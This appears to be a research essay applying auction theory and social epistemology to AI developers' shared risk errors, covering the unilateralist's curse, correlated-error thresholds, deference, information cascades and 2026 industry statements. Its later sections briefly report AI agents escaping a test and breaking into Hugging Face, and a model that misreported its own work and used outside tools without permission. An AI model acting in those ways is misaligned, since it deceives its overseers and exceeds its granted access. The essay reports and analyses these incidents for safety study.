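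Few people manage this in experiments. In one series that Thaler describes, groups of three to five bidders made about 65% of the profit that rational bidding would have earned. Groups of six or seven lost $0.88 per auction, when rational bidders would have made $4.68. The larger groups should have bid more cautiously, but they bid more aggressively to beat the extra competition. In a similar experiment, construction managers who bid for contracts professionally did no better than students. The experimenters thought the managers had learned rules of thumb that worked only in their own trade. AI developers may lack even such rules, because they make relatively few decisions about frontier systems and seldom find out how close they came to disaster.

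### What it means for estimates to be affiliated

Wilson's model assumes that the bidders' errors are independent. Milgrom and Weber (1982), in *A Theory of Auctions and Competitive Bidding*, replaced this with a weaker assumption called affiliation. Roughly, estimates are affiliated if a high value of one makes high values of the others more likely.

The exact definition compares pairs of possible outcomes. Let z and z′ be two lists, each giving a value for every variable in the model, such as the bidders' estimates and the amount of oil. Write z∨z′ for the list that takes the larger of the two values in each position, and z∧z′ for the list that takes the smaller. If f is the joint probability density, the variables are affiliated when, for every z and z′,

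f(z∨z′) f(z∧z′) ≥ f(z) f(z′)

Suppose there are two companies, and each company's estimate can only be high or low. If z = (high, low) and z′ = (low, high), then z∨z′ = (high, high) and z∧z′ = (low, low). The inequality requires the probability of (high, high) times the probability of (low, low) to be at least as large as the probability of (high, low) times the probability of (low, high).

Suppose half of all tracts are rich and half are poor, and each company's survey is right 80% of the time, independently of whether the other's is right. Both estimates are high on 34% of tracts and both are low on 34%. Only the first company's estimate is high on 16%, and only the second's is high on the other 16%. The estimates are affiliated, since 0.34 × 0.34 is larger than 0.16 × 0.16. They are correlated because both depend on how much oil the tract holds. If both are high, the tract is 94% likely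 to be rich.

Now suppose every tract is poor, but both companies use the same software, which misreads the rock on half the tracts. Each company has an 80% chance of a high estimate on the misread tracts and a 20% chance on the others. The companies agree exactly as often as before, but two high estimates are no longer evidence of oil.

Milgrom and Weber point out that affiliation allows for bidders whose estimation errors are positively correlated. It also covers estimates that move together for other reasons, and most of Milgrom and Weber's results do not depend on the reason. The reason matters for AI developers, because only a shared error makes their agreement less trustworthy.

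The same ambiguity arises in the model with common error. If V* and each developer's error both have a variance of 1, the correlation between two developers' estimates is (1 + ρ)/2, which is 0.5 when the errors are independent and 0.75 when ρ = 0.5. But more accurate developers, whose errors are independent and have a variance of 1/3, would also produce a correlation of 0.75. Distinguishing these cases requires comparing the estimates with what happened, not just with one another.

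### How high the bar should be

A developer has no bid to shade, but it can demand a higher estimate before acting. Bostrom and colleagues' thresholds of 0.54 for two agents and 1 for four apply to independent errors. The best threshold, T, is the point at which the most optimistic agent should expect the step to be worth exactly nothing:

E[V* | highest estimate = T] = 0

The same condition gives the best threshold when errors are correlated. With the variance of V* and the total error variance both held at 1, the thresholds are:

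| Error correlation (ρ) | Two developers | Four developers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

These thresholds are close to the average gap between the highest estimate and the group's average. That gap shrinks in proportion to √(1−ρ) as ρ rises. When ρ = 1, every developer has the same estimate, so a developer learns nothing from being the most optimistic and has no reason to correct for it.

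Overestimating or underestimating ρ leads to worse decisions. Suppose there are four developers and ρ is 0.5. With the correct threshold of 0.72, at least one of them takes a step worth −1 about 13% of the time, and all of them pass up a step worth +1 about 12% of the time. If they wrongly believe their errors are independent and use a threshold of 1, they take the bad step 7% of the time but miss the good one 20% of the time. If they believe their errors are identical and use a threshold of 0, they take the bad step 37% of the time.

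A lower threshold does not mean that the developers' estimates are safer to act on. Developers with identical errors are right to use a threshold of 0, but they all still take the bad step 16% of the time. The threshold corrects only for the independent error that makes one developer more optimistic than the rest. If two developers with independent errors also share an equally large common error, the best threshold rises only from 0.54 to 0.55. Developers should raise their thresholds by the amount of any field-wide bias, but a developer cannot learn that amount by assuming that its own estimate is the highest.

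The zero in the last row also depends on the assumption that the steps under consideration are worth nothing on average. If they were worth −1 on average, even a lone developer should wait for an estimate above +1.

### Acting only when it matters

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument, adapted from Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer's (1998) work on juries. Suppose n researchers are each deciding whether to publish a risky paper. Publication is equally likely to be good or bad, and each researcher has a private impression of which it is that is right with probability p, greater than one half.

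If they all plan to publish on a favourable impression, a researcher who has one should consider the case where the other n − 1 stay silent because their impressions are all unfavourable. Her own cancels out one of theirs, and the chance that publication is good is

1 / (1 + (p/(1−p))^(n−2))

With three or more researchers this is below one half, so she should stay silent. The plan is not an equilibrium, because a researcher who expects the others to follow it does better by deviating.

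Nobody ever publishing isn't an equilibrium either, at least in this case. The others' silence would then reveal nothing about their impressions, so a researcher with a favourable impression should publish. *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed* sets the probability of publishing after a favourable impression so that each researcher is indifferent between publishing and staying silent.

For five researchers whose impressions are right 75% of the time, that probability is 43%. If the paper is harmful, the chance that somebody publishes it is also 43%, compared with 76% if everyone simply follows their own impression. However, a good paper goes unpublished 14% of the time. As the group grows, the chance of harmful publication levels off at about 42% instead of approaching certainty. Rational caution removes much of the curse, but a majority vote among the five would be wrong only 10% of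 the time.

With five researchers whose impressions are independent, the formula gives about a 4% chance that publication is good. That chance rises to 20% if each impression has a 50% chance of just repeating one widely read report, the report is right 75% of the time, and nobody can tell which impressions repeat it. If each impression has a 90% chance of repeating the report, the chance that publication is good rises to 45%.

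A researcher who reasons this way therefore has to know how much the group's impressions have in common, how accurate they are, and how the others will behave. When half the impressions are echoes, the equilibrium chance of publishing on a favourable impression rises from 43% to about 50%, and the error rate of a majority vote nearly doubles, to 19%.

The evidence on whether people reason like this is mixed. The post cites experiments in which individual jurors responded to the strategic situation much as the theory predicts, and a study of US federal auctions in which firms seemed to allow for the winner's curse. In *It Only Takes One*, Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024) tested unilateral decisions more directly in eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including scenario studies with AI researchers, doctors and elected policymakers. People usually acted too readily, often going ahead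 when their own information made a step look only slightly better than the alternative.

Lewis and colleagues also found that people disliked being solely responsible for an unexpectedly bad outcome, which reduced excessive action when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high. Frontier AI companies are in roughly that position. But this restraint may weaken if their errors are correlated, because a company that sees its competitors about to take the same step will not expect to bear the blame alone.

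### Public information and the linkage principle

Bidders who fear the winner's curse bid less, which is bad for the seller. Milgrom and Weber proved that a seller can raise the average price by publishing what it knows about the object, such as the results of its own survey. They also proved that no policy does better than always reporting this information honestly. If the seller reported only good news, rational bidders would take silence as a bad sign.

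According to the linkage principle, an auction raises more money on average when the price reflects more of the bidders' private information. A public survey gives all bidders shared information, so the winner is less likely to have been misled by its own estimate, and all of them can bid closer to their own estimates. Open auctions with rising prices have a similar advantage over sealed bids because the remaining bidders can see when others drop out.

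The counterpart for developers would be a published test result or a regulator's assessment. Suppose that five developers have identical errors and a 16% chance of taking a step worth −1. An outside body then publishes an estimate that is just as accurate but whose error is independent of theirs. If the developers act on the average of this estimate and their own, the chance falls to 8%. If the outside body used the same test and made the same mistake, its estimate would match theirs and the chance would stay at 16%.

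When developers' errors are only partly correlated, relying on a public estimate that contains only the common error can still help because, like a shared procedure, it removes each developer's individual error. At ρ = 0.5, it lowers the chance that at least one of five developers takes the bad step from 41% to 8%. Adding more reports with the same common error would leave that chance at 8%, but adding one equally accurate report with an independent error would lower it to about 2%.

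A seller has less reason to care whether public information corrects the bidders' shared error or repeats it. Milgrom and Weber's theorem requires only that the information be affiliated with the other variables in the model, so a survey that repeated the shared error could still raise the average price. It would bring the bidders' estimates closer together and reduce their fear of overpaying, though they might all still be wrong about the tract's value.

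### Where the comparison fails

An auction can reward a bidder for knowing something the others do not. Milgrom and Weber describe a case in which two bidders have the same good estimate and a third has a less accurate but independent one. The two better-informed bidders bid against each other until neither expects a profit, while the third may still make money. AI developers get no comparable reward for assessing risk independently. Using the same tests as everyone else is cheaper and may be easier to defend if something goes wrong.

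The higher threshold is also unnecessary if someone else will reliably catch the mistake. In Armstrong's example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should almost certainly pass it on, because later stages of testing exist to find such problems. A developer could make the same argument if independent evaluators checked its systems before release, but not if those evaluators relied on the same methods and missed the same dangers.

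Only one bidder wins an oil tract, but every AI developer can take the same dangerous step. A company that raises its threshold for taking that step may therefore delay it by only a few months, unless its competitors raise theirs too.

The most important difference between oil auctions and AI development is who bears the loss from a mistake. An oil company that overestimates a tract loses its own money, so it has good reason to shade its bids and study its past losses. An AI developer doesn't pay a bid, and if its system causes a catastrophe, most of the loss falls on people who had no say in the decision. Raising its threshold would cost the developer revenue, while most of the benefit would go to others. A developer could therefore understand the winner's curse and still have too little reason to correct for it.

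## Why can deferring to peers not correct an error they share?

Even if AI developers cared only about the common good and followed the principle of conformity faithfully, they could all take a bad step together. This is because every version of the principle corrects for differences between developers' judgments but not for mistakes they share.

Averaging developers' estimates cancels only the errors they don't share. The average's expected value is V* + b regardless of the number of developers, so the shared error b remains.

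Majority voting doesn't correct a shared error either. Bostrom and colleagues favour voting partly because it in effect follows the median estimate, which one outlier can't move far, but a shared error moves the median as much as the mean. Suppose a shared error makes a step worth −1 look worth +1, and individual errors have a standard deviation of 1. A majority of five developers then approves the step 97% of the time, compared with 3% without the shared error.

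Forms of deference that need no communication fail too. If one arbitrarily chosen developer decides for everyone, that developer will have the shared error. A developer that acts only if it expects to win an imagined vote will correctly expect to win, because the others have made the same mistake. Deferring to an existing institution helps only if the institution doesn't share the error, and Bostrom and colleagues concede that this rule may sometimes mean deferring to "biased procedures or agents".

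Who gets to vote can also create a bias. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some organisations never develop the ability to take a step because they think it is a bad idea, so a vote among those able to act leaves them out. Suppose that errors are independent and unbiased across all the organisations that might have built frontier AI, and that half of the error variance comes from an organisation's lasting outlook on the technology and half from the question at hand. If only organisations with a more optimistic outlook than average enter the field, the chance that each will take a step worth −1 rises from 16% to 29%. The chance that a majority of five will take it rises from 3% to 15%, so the vote is hardly safer than one organisation picked at random from the whole population.

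### What a tight consensus shows

Developers cannot detect a shared error from how much they disagree, because subtracting one developer's estimate from another's removes V*, b and C, which are the same in both. Only the idiosyncratic terms remain, so the expected variance of the estimates around their own average is σ²(1−ρ).

If five unbiased developers make independent errors with σ = 1, their estimates have a standard deviation of about 1, and dividing by √5 correctly gives the average a standard error of 0.45. If the errors are correlated at ρ = 0.9, the standard deviation of the estimates falls to 0.32 and the same calculation gives 0.14. The average then looks three times as precise, but its actual error has a standard deviation of 0.96, more than double that with independent errors.

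In *Group Judgments* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes an experiment in which 56 students guessed how many beans were in a jar of 850. Their average guess was 871, closer than all but one of the individual guesses. He also describes how guesses tend to shift towards 500 if an experimenter casually mentions beforehand that many such jars hold that number. The average is then likely to be too low, and no one could tell why from the guesses alone.

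Unanimous agreement can even suggest a shared error. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) analysed police line-ups in which a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. They assumed that 1% of line-ups are so biased that witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. If the suspect is equally likely to be guilty or innocent beforehand, three unanimous witnesses raise the chance of guilt to about 94%. With ten, it falls to about 59%, because ten witnesses at a fair line-up would rarely all pick the suspect, so a biased line-up becomes the likelier explanation.

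Dewan, in *When Consensus Acquits*, derives a formula for a similar problem, in which somebody may have forced a panel of judges to convict. It also fits developers who might share a blind spot. Let λ be the chance of a shared failure that makes all n developers approve a step whether it is safe or not. Otherwise, each developer independently judges correctly with probability p. If k of them approve, and k is less than n, the odds that the step is safe are multiplied by

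(p/(1−p))^(2k−n)

If all n approve, the odds are multiplied by

[(1−λ)pⁿ + λ] / [(1−λ)(1−p)ⁿ + λ]

With five developers and p = 0.8, four approvals out of five multiply the odds that the step is safe by 64. Five approvals would multiply them by 1,024 if a shared failure were impossible, but by only about 7 if λ is 5%. If the odds start out even and λ is 5%, the step is 98% likely to be safe after four approvals and 88% likely after five. Five approvals are weaker evidence of safety than four once λ exceeds about 0.5%.

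A shared failure never produces dissent here, so one refusal proves that the others were judging for themselves. Real refusals are harder to interpret, because a company might object to a rival's release for commercial reasons, and a blind spot might affect four developers out of five. Dellsén (2021), in *Consensus versus Unanimity*, nevertheless argues that for laypeople, a consensus with some dissent is often stronger evidence than unanimity. One such consensus is the roughly 97% agreement among climate scientists on human-caused warming.

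### When a peer's agreement adds evidence

Philosophers have argued about whether experts who depend on one another should count separately. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. If X and Y both believe a hypothesis H, the strength of their combined testimony is

[P(X believes H | H) / P(X believes H | not H)] × [P(Y believes H | X does, H) / P(Y believes H | X does, not H)]

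Suppose X is right 80% of the time, so the left-hand ratio is 4. If Y is equally accurate and makes independent errors, the right-hand ratio is also 4, and their agreement raises even odds to 16 to 1. If Y always copies X, the right-hand ratio is 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. The same is true if Y copies X only 40% of the time, as long as Y is just as likely to agree when X is wrong as when X is right. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector.

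The philosopher Jennifer Lackey objected in 2013 that people who take a belief from someone else often do add evidence by agreeing. *Belief Dependence* (Barnett 2019) illustrates her argument with a student, Chad, who copies an exam answer from his classmate Beth. If Chad checks the answer first, or at least considers whether Beth is reliable, his agreement is some evidence that the answer is right. For example, if Beth is right 80% of the time and Chad catches half of her mistakes without introducing any of his own, an answer they agree on is 89% likely to be right. If he copied blindly, it would be 80%.

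Barnett accepts this but replies that critical thinking isn't enough to make opinions count separately. Suppose millions of people judge the sex of a chick by a method that is right 90% of the time and that nobody can misapply. They may have discovered the method separately, and each may have good reasons to trust it. Their unanimous verdict is still no more reliable than one person's. Barnett asks whether an observer could have predicted the agreement with certainty. By that standard, five developers who correctly run the same test on the same model have made one judgment, even if they have never spoken to one another.

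Barnett also describes someone who adopts the majority view of three reliable friends. She may be more accurate than any of them, but anyone who already knows the friends' answers learns nothing from hers. Similarly, a developer that adopts its peers' majority view improves its own judgment but stops being a source of evidence for the others.

Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that the formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, makes a related criticism of Dellsén's (2020) proof that agreement among more autonomous experts is more reliable. Dellsén assumes that dependent and autonomous groups are equally likely to agree on a true hypothesis. Because dependent groups agree more often overall, this means that all their extra agreement is on false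 hypotheses. Assuming instead that both groups are equally likely to agree on a false hypothesis would reverse the result.

Wright's criticism seems right. If developers become more alike because they have shown each other where their analyses go wrong, their agreement may be more trustworthy, but it is less trustworthy if they have just adopted the same untested premise. Wright thinks autonomy is valuable mainly because it lets people with different skills and knowledge challenge a hypothesis from different directions. Ten identical experts who each decide alone don't provide that benefit, because they are more like one expert checking the same evidence ten times.

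### Why discussion may not help

Sunstein's review of experiments gives little reason to expect deliberation to expose a shared error, although it could in principle, if someone notices a flaw that nobody had seen alone. People who discuss a question in a group usually end up closer in their views and more confident, even when they are wrong. On questions with definite answers, groups tend to do about as well as their average member, or slightly better, but worse than their best one. In one experiment on telling lies from truth, people were right 48% of the time before discussion and about as often afterwards.

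Discussion works better on crosswords and brainteasers, where members can recognise a correct answer when they hear it. According to research that Sunstein cites, a group can converge on the truth if some members already favour it and all members agree on how to demonstrate it. A shared error makes it unlikely that anyone will favour the truth at the start, and AI developers have no agreed way of proving that an untried system is safe.

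Sunstein writes that group members may keep useful information to themselves because they take the majority's confidence as evidence that they are mistaken, or because they fear disapproval. He quotes a 2004 US Senate report on the intelligence agencies' belief that Iraq had active weapons programmes. The presumption was so strong that the agencies did not use their own procedures for challenging assumptions, such as assigning teams to argue the opposite case.

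### Watching what others do

Developers can also influence one another without discussion, by acting in sequence. In 1992 the economist Abhijit Banerjee, and separately Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, showed how this can produce an information cascade, in which people rationally ignore their own evidence and follow those who acted before them.

Suppose five developers decide in turn whether to take the same step. The step is equally likely to be good or bad, and each developer makes a private assessment that is right 75% of the time, independently of the others. Each sees what earlier developers did but not their assessments, and follows its own assessment if the evidence is evenly balanced.

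The first developer follows its own assessment. The second does too, because if its assessment contradicts the first developer's choice, the evidence is evenly balanced. If both proceed, the third knows that both assessments were favourable. It then proceeds even if its own assessment is unfavourable, because the favourable ones outnumber it two to one. Later developers therefore can't infer the third's assessment from its choice, so the fourth and fifth are in the same position and also proceed.

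If the step is bad, there is a 6.25% chance that the first two developers both wrongly proceed, and the other three then follow them. If each had followed its own assessment, all five would have proceeded only 0.1% of the time. But watching others also lowers the chance that at least one proceeds, from 76% to 44%, because everyone else holds back if the first two do. Watching others therefore has much the same effect as a higher error correlation, because the later developers repeat the early developers' individual errors.

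The five releases reflect only two independent judgments, so the step is 90% likely to be good. An outsider who counted five independent judgments would put the probability at 99.6%. If the first two developers had also relied on a single test result, the five releases would rest on one judgment, and all five developers would take a bad step 25% of the time. Adding developers would not help much, because even a very long sequence of developers with independent assessments would follow one another into a bad step about 10% of the time. By contrast, a majority vote among 25 of them would be wrong less than 1% of the time.

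Cascades arise because a decision to proceed or hold back conveys little information. *Consensus and Disagreement* (Banerjee and Compte, 2023) notes that rational people can infer one another's information when their choices vary continuously. Developers could therefore avoid a cascade by publishing numerical estimates before acting, but this would not correct an error already present in all the estimates.

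In Banerjee and Compte's model, people repeatedly average their opinions with their neighbours' and sometimes misunderstand what they hear. One person's error spreads to their neighbours and comes back reinforced. People give their own initial opinions less weight than would be best for the group, partly because they ignore how their errors will affect others. A network in which everyone listens to one central person does worse than a ring or a fully connected network, because the central person passes related errors to everyone else.

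### What deference still achieves

A shared error doesn't make it better for each developer to act alone. If every developer's estimate is negative, the average is negative too and no majority approves the step, so developers who use either rule will never take a bad step that all of them would have rejected individually. Suppose five developers have independent errors with σ = 1 and a shared bias of +0.5. At least one of them would take a step worth −1 84% of the time, but their average would favour it only 13% of the time. With a bias of +1.5, the average would favour the bad step 87% of the time, but if each developer were free to act, at least one would take it 99.7% of the time.

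A developer that suspects a shared bias can also allow for it by being less certain. Suppose the step's true value comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the same five developers' estimates average +1. If the developer is sure there is no bias, the chance that the step is harmful is 2%. If it thinks the bias could be in either direction, with a standard deviation of 1, the chance is 27%.

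The step still looks beneficial on average, so the added uncertainty changes the decision only for a developer that weighs losses more heavily than gains. A developer certain that there is no bias should hold back only if it weighs losses about 270 times as heavily as gains, but with the wider uncertainty, about five times is enough. That seems a reasonable weight for an irreversible loss.

It is hard to know how much uncertainty to add, because nobody can detect the developers' shared bias from their own estimates alone. Evidence of it usually has to come from comparing them with somebody else. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-funded studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Part of the gap could reflect which drugs the companies chose to study. But a reader who looked only at company-funded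 studies could not have found the gap, however many they read.

### When the shared error is too much caution

If the field-wide bias is towards caution, the unilateralist's curse partly offsets it, and deferring to peers removes that benefit. Suppose a step is worth +1, but a shared bias of −1.5 makes it look harmful to the typical developer. If developers also make independent errors with σ = 1, a majority of five approves the step 17% of the time. If any one of the five can proceed alone, at least one does so 84% of the time.

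This is the best argument for unilateral action, and some historical cases support it. In the 1840s, the Hungarian doctor Ignaz Semmelweis made colleagues wash their hands before delivering babies, against prevailing medical opinion, and far fewer mothers died. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with the same access presumably thought that was wrong. They concede that such actions may have benefited humanity overall, because people in the past were often far too deferential to authority.

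Bostrom and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that this record is a good guide. People may remember the successes better than the failures. Scientists have probably become less deferential since the Enlightenment, because they now win prizes for originality, so there may be less excess caution left to offset.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat's case shows how hard it can be to judge a threat. In 1939 he realised that a nuclear chain reaction might make a bomb possible, and at first he decided to tell nobody. After war broke out, he confided in colleagues because he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb, and this helped start the British bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

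An AI developer that acts alone can do much more to remedy excessive caution among developers than excessive optimism. It can take a good step that the others avoid, but its refusal to take a bad step does not stop the others from taking it. A developer that follows its peers in its actions should therefore still tell them when it thinks they are wrong.

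## How far do developers' risk judgments actually agree?

The value of having several developers' judgments depends heavily on the correlation between their errors, ρ, but nobody appears to have measured it for AI companies. To measure it, researchers would need several developers to estimate answers to the same questions, each recording its estimates before seeing the others'. They would also need the true answers to compute the errors.

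These conditions are hard to meet. Companies mostly assess their own models, so they seldom answer the same question, and they can read one another's published assessments before making their own. If every developer is too cautious to release a model, nobody sees what would have happened, so a record built from released models would leave out those cases. The record would also have to cover many questions. If two developers' errors showed a correlation of 0.5 over 20 questions, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.07 to 0.77. With 100 questions, it would still run from about 0.34 to 0.63.

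No public dataset seems to meet all these conditions. Forecasts of test results come closest, because anyone can score them once the results are in.

### Similar estimates, different errors

Similar estimates don't imply similar errors, so agreement between developers can't substitute for a measure of how their errors correlate. Suppose developers A and B each estimate the value of four steps. The table gives their estimates and two possible sets of true values.

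| Step | A's estimate | B's estimate | True value, case 1 | Errors of A and B, case 1 | True value, case 2 | Errors of A and B, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3 | +3 | +2 | +1, +1 | −1 | +4, +4 |
| 2 | +1 | +1 | +2 | −1, −1 | −1 | +2, +2 |
| 3 | −1 | −3 | −2 | +1, −1 | −1 | 0, −2 |
| 4 | −3 | −1 | −2 | −1, +1 | −1 | −2, 0 |

Each developer's estimates are the same in both cases, so the correlation between A's and B's estimates is 0.8 in both. In case 1, A and B agree because both can tell good steps from bad ones. They make the right decision every time, and their errors have a correlation of zero. In case 2, every step is slightly harmful, so all the variation in their estimates is error. Their errors have a correlation of 0.8, and both developers take the same two bad steps.

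Disagreement can also be misleading, because developers whose ratings never match can still have perfectly correlated errors. Suppose developer C rates every step two points lower than A does. They make opposite decisions about step 2, but correlation ignores the constant gap between their ratings. A proper measurement would also have to report each developer's average error.

### What people say about the chance of catastrophe

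Heads of AI companies have given quite different estimates of how likely AI is to end in disaster. Amodei put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, has said up to 20%. Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, thinks catastrophe is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the underlying risk "actually pretty high" in an interview quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), but he was optimistic because he expected people to rally against the danger as it grew.

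Some of these people use "doom" to mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. Even one person's estimate can vary widely with the definition. In 2023 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, put the chance that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI at 20%. He put the chance that humanity will have "irreversibly messed up our future" in the same period at 46%, according to *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*. Those two estimates are much further apart than Amodei's and Musk's.

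Risk estimates are also hard to compare when their deadlines differ. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade at over 10%. Amodei's 25% covers a broader range of bad outcomes and has no deadline, so the two men could hold identical beliefs. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, whose own estimate is 10–20%, says that anyone who offers such a number is "just giving you their gut feeling".

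Estimates of AI risk vary widely even among people answering the same survey question. The 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI covered 2,778 researchers who had published in leading venues. Asked about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment within 100 years, they gave a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%, so a minority must have given much higher figures. In February 2026, 59 attendees at the Summit on Existential Security, most of whom already took such risks seriously, gave a median estimate of 25% for the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The middle half of their answers ranged from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%.

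A newer survey by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland asked 272 researchers about 24 risks and defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the researchers estimated a 12% chance that AI's dangerous capabilities would cause such a catastrophe by 2030 despite efforts to prevent it, and a chance above 20% without those efforts. The survey's definition of catastrophe includes an expensive cyberattack that kills nobody, so the 12% is not comparable with the 5% or the 25%.

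Answers as far apart as 5% and 95% can't all be near the truth, so idiosyncratic error on this question must be large. But the spread of estimates doesn't show how much error they share, so ρ could still be high.

### Arguments about who should be in control

Company leaders also disagree about what the danger is. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) described the proposals that several of them published in July 2026 as "competing theories of danger". Amodei wanted mandatory safety tests and tighter controls on the chips and techniques that help China build powerful models. A day later Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, presented wide access to superintelligence as protection against a future run by a few companies and governments. Both wrote about a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and they still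 reached different conclusions.

By November, developers were arguing over whether people should ever hand decisions to superintelligent AI. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would do this and in many cases should. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people "to have the agency over the future". Amodei had said in February that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in safety-critical cases, but he also expected many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

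Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering free will, and insisted that AI should answer to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He also accused rival leaders of "vibes-based" positioning (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). So the leaders may agree more than the headlines suggested.

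This dispute is mostly about values. Two people could agree exactly on how often an AI system would make a fatal mistake and still disagree about whether it should have the final say. The dispute is therefore weak evidence that developers assess risk independently. Both sides also shared a premise, since Mills reported that recent breakthroughs had convinced insiders that superintelligence was imminent. If that premise is wrong, both sides made the same error.

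### The petition to pace the frontier

The best-known case of agreement is "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that more than 1,200 employees of rival AI companies signed in July 2026. They asked the US government to support an international effort to find ways to deliberately slow AI development, particularly once AI systems do much of the research themselves. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. Tyler Johnston, who founded the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Nolan that such a strong consensus among bitter rivals was "a warning that we really ought to pay attention to".

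The statement is a warning, but its 1,200 signatures are not 1,200 independent judgments. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in only a week before the statement appeared, so the signatories shared a vivid piece of evidence. The wording also made room for people with different views, since it asked only for the means to carry out a slowdown, not for a slowdown yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi praised the drafters for leaving the most serious risks ambiguous so that more people could sign. The post also quotes Nate Soares, a critic of the statement, who summarised expert opinion as a split between a 2–20% chance that AI destroys civilisation and a chance above 90%. Someone from either camp could reasonably have signed, and a signature doesn't show how strong the signer's opinion is.

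Support also varied by company. A count quoted by thezvi, which uses staff numbers from LinkedIn, puts the signatories at 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff. The differences could reflect how worried people at each company were, or whom the organisers reached. A company also may not have a single judgment to compare with its rivals'. At Meta, the chief scientist signed while Zuckerberg, in the same week, professed surprise that discussion of AI was "so filled with doom", as Semafor's *AI leaders back calls for US to pace tech development* (2026) reported.

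Two statements from September 2026 come closer to a shared assessment of risk. According to Axios, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Hubinger said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Senior researchers at two rival companies agreed that existing methods were inadequate, which doesn't fit the idea that everyone in the field is blind to the danger.

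Both companies nevertheless kept building more capable systems. One explanation, given in the petition, is that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. This makes companies' decisions a poor substitute for their risk estimates in measuring ρ. If two companies release risky models in the same month, they may have misread the evidence in the same way, or each may have seen the danger but released its model for fear of falling behind the other.

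Public statements may also be strategic. Some people dismissed Hubinger's warning as "fear marketing" ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing. However, Robert O'Callahan, who signed the petition, writes in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that everyone he knows who signed it is sincere.

### When OpenAI held back a model

Companies do sometimes diverge in their decisions about risk. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. In the *Wall Street Journal* article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Zeff (2026) called this a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release on safety grounds. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it was also more often dishonest about what it had and hadn't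 done, and more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, at times using outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

OpenAI had already said in August that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in an earlier Astra model, and had paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It also paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, according to Fortune (2026).

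These decisions show that a company's own tests can lead it to cancel a release that would have made it money. They are much weaker evidence that OpenAI judges risk independently of its competitors. No other developer published an assessment of GPT-6.1 Astra to compare with OpenAI's, and its rivals might also have cancelled the release if they had seen the same results. The tests also caught the problem, so it was not one that every developer missed.

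### Different fears, the same reading of a test

The evidence of disagreement makes it implausible that developers hold identical views about AI's long-run dangers. But it does not establish that their errors are fairly independent, or that the original model of the curse is a good guide. A decision about one AI model also depends on narrower beliefs, especially about what a test result shows, and developers could share those while disagreeing about nearly everything else.

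Suppose two companies are each about to test a model that might be able to help someone make a biological weapon. Before the test, one company thinks there is a 25% chance that its model is dangerous, and the other thinks the chance is 5%. Both believe that a safe model is 50 times as likely as a dangerous one to get a reassuring result. Each will release its model if the remaining risk is below 1%.

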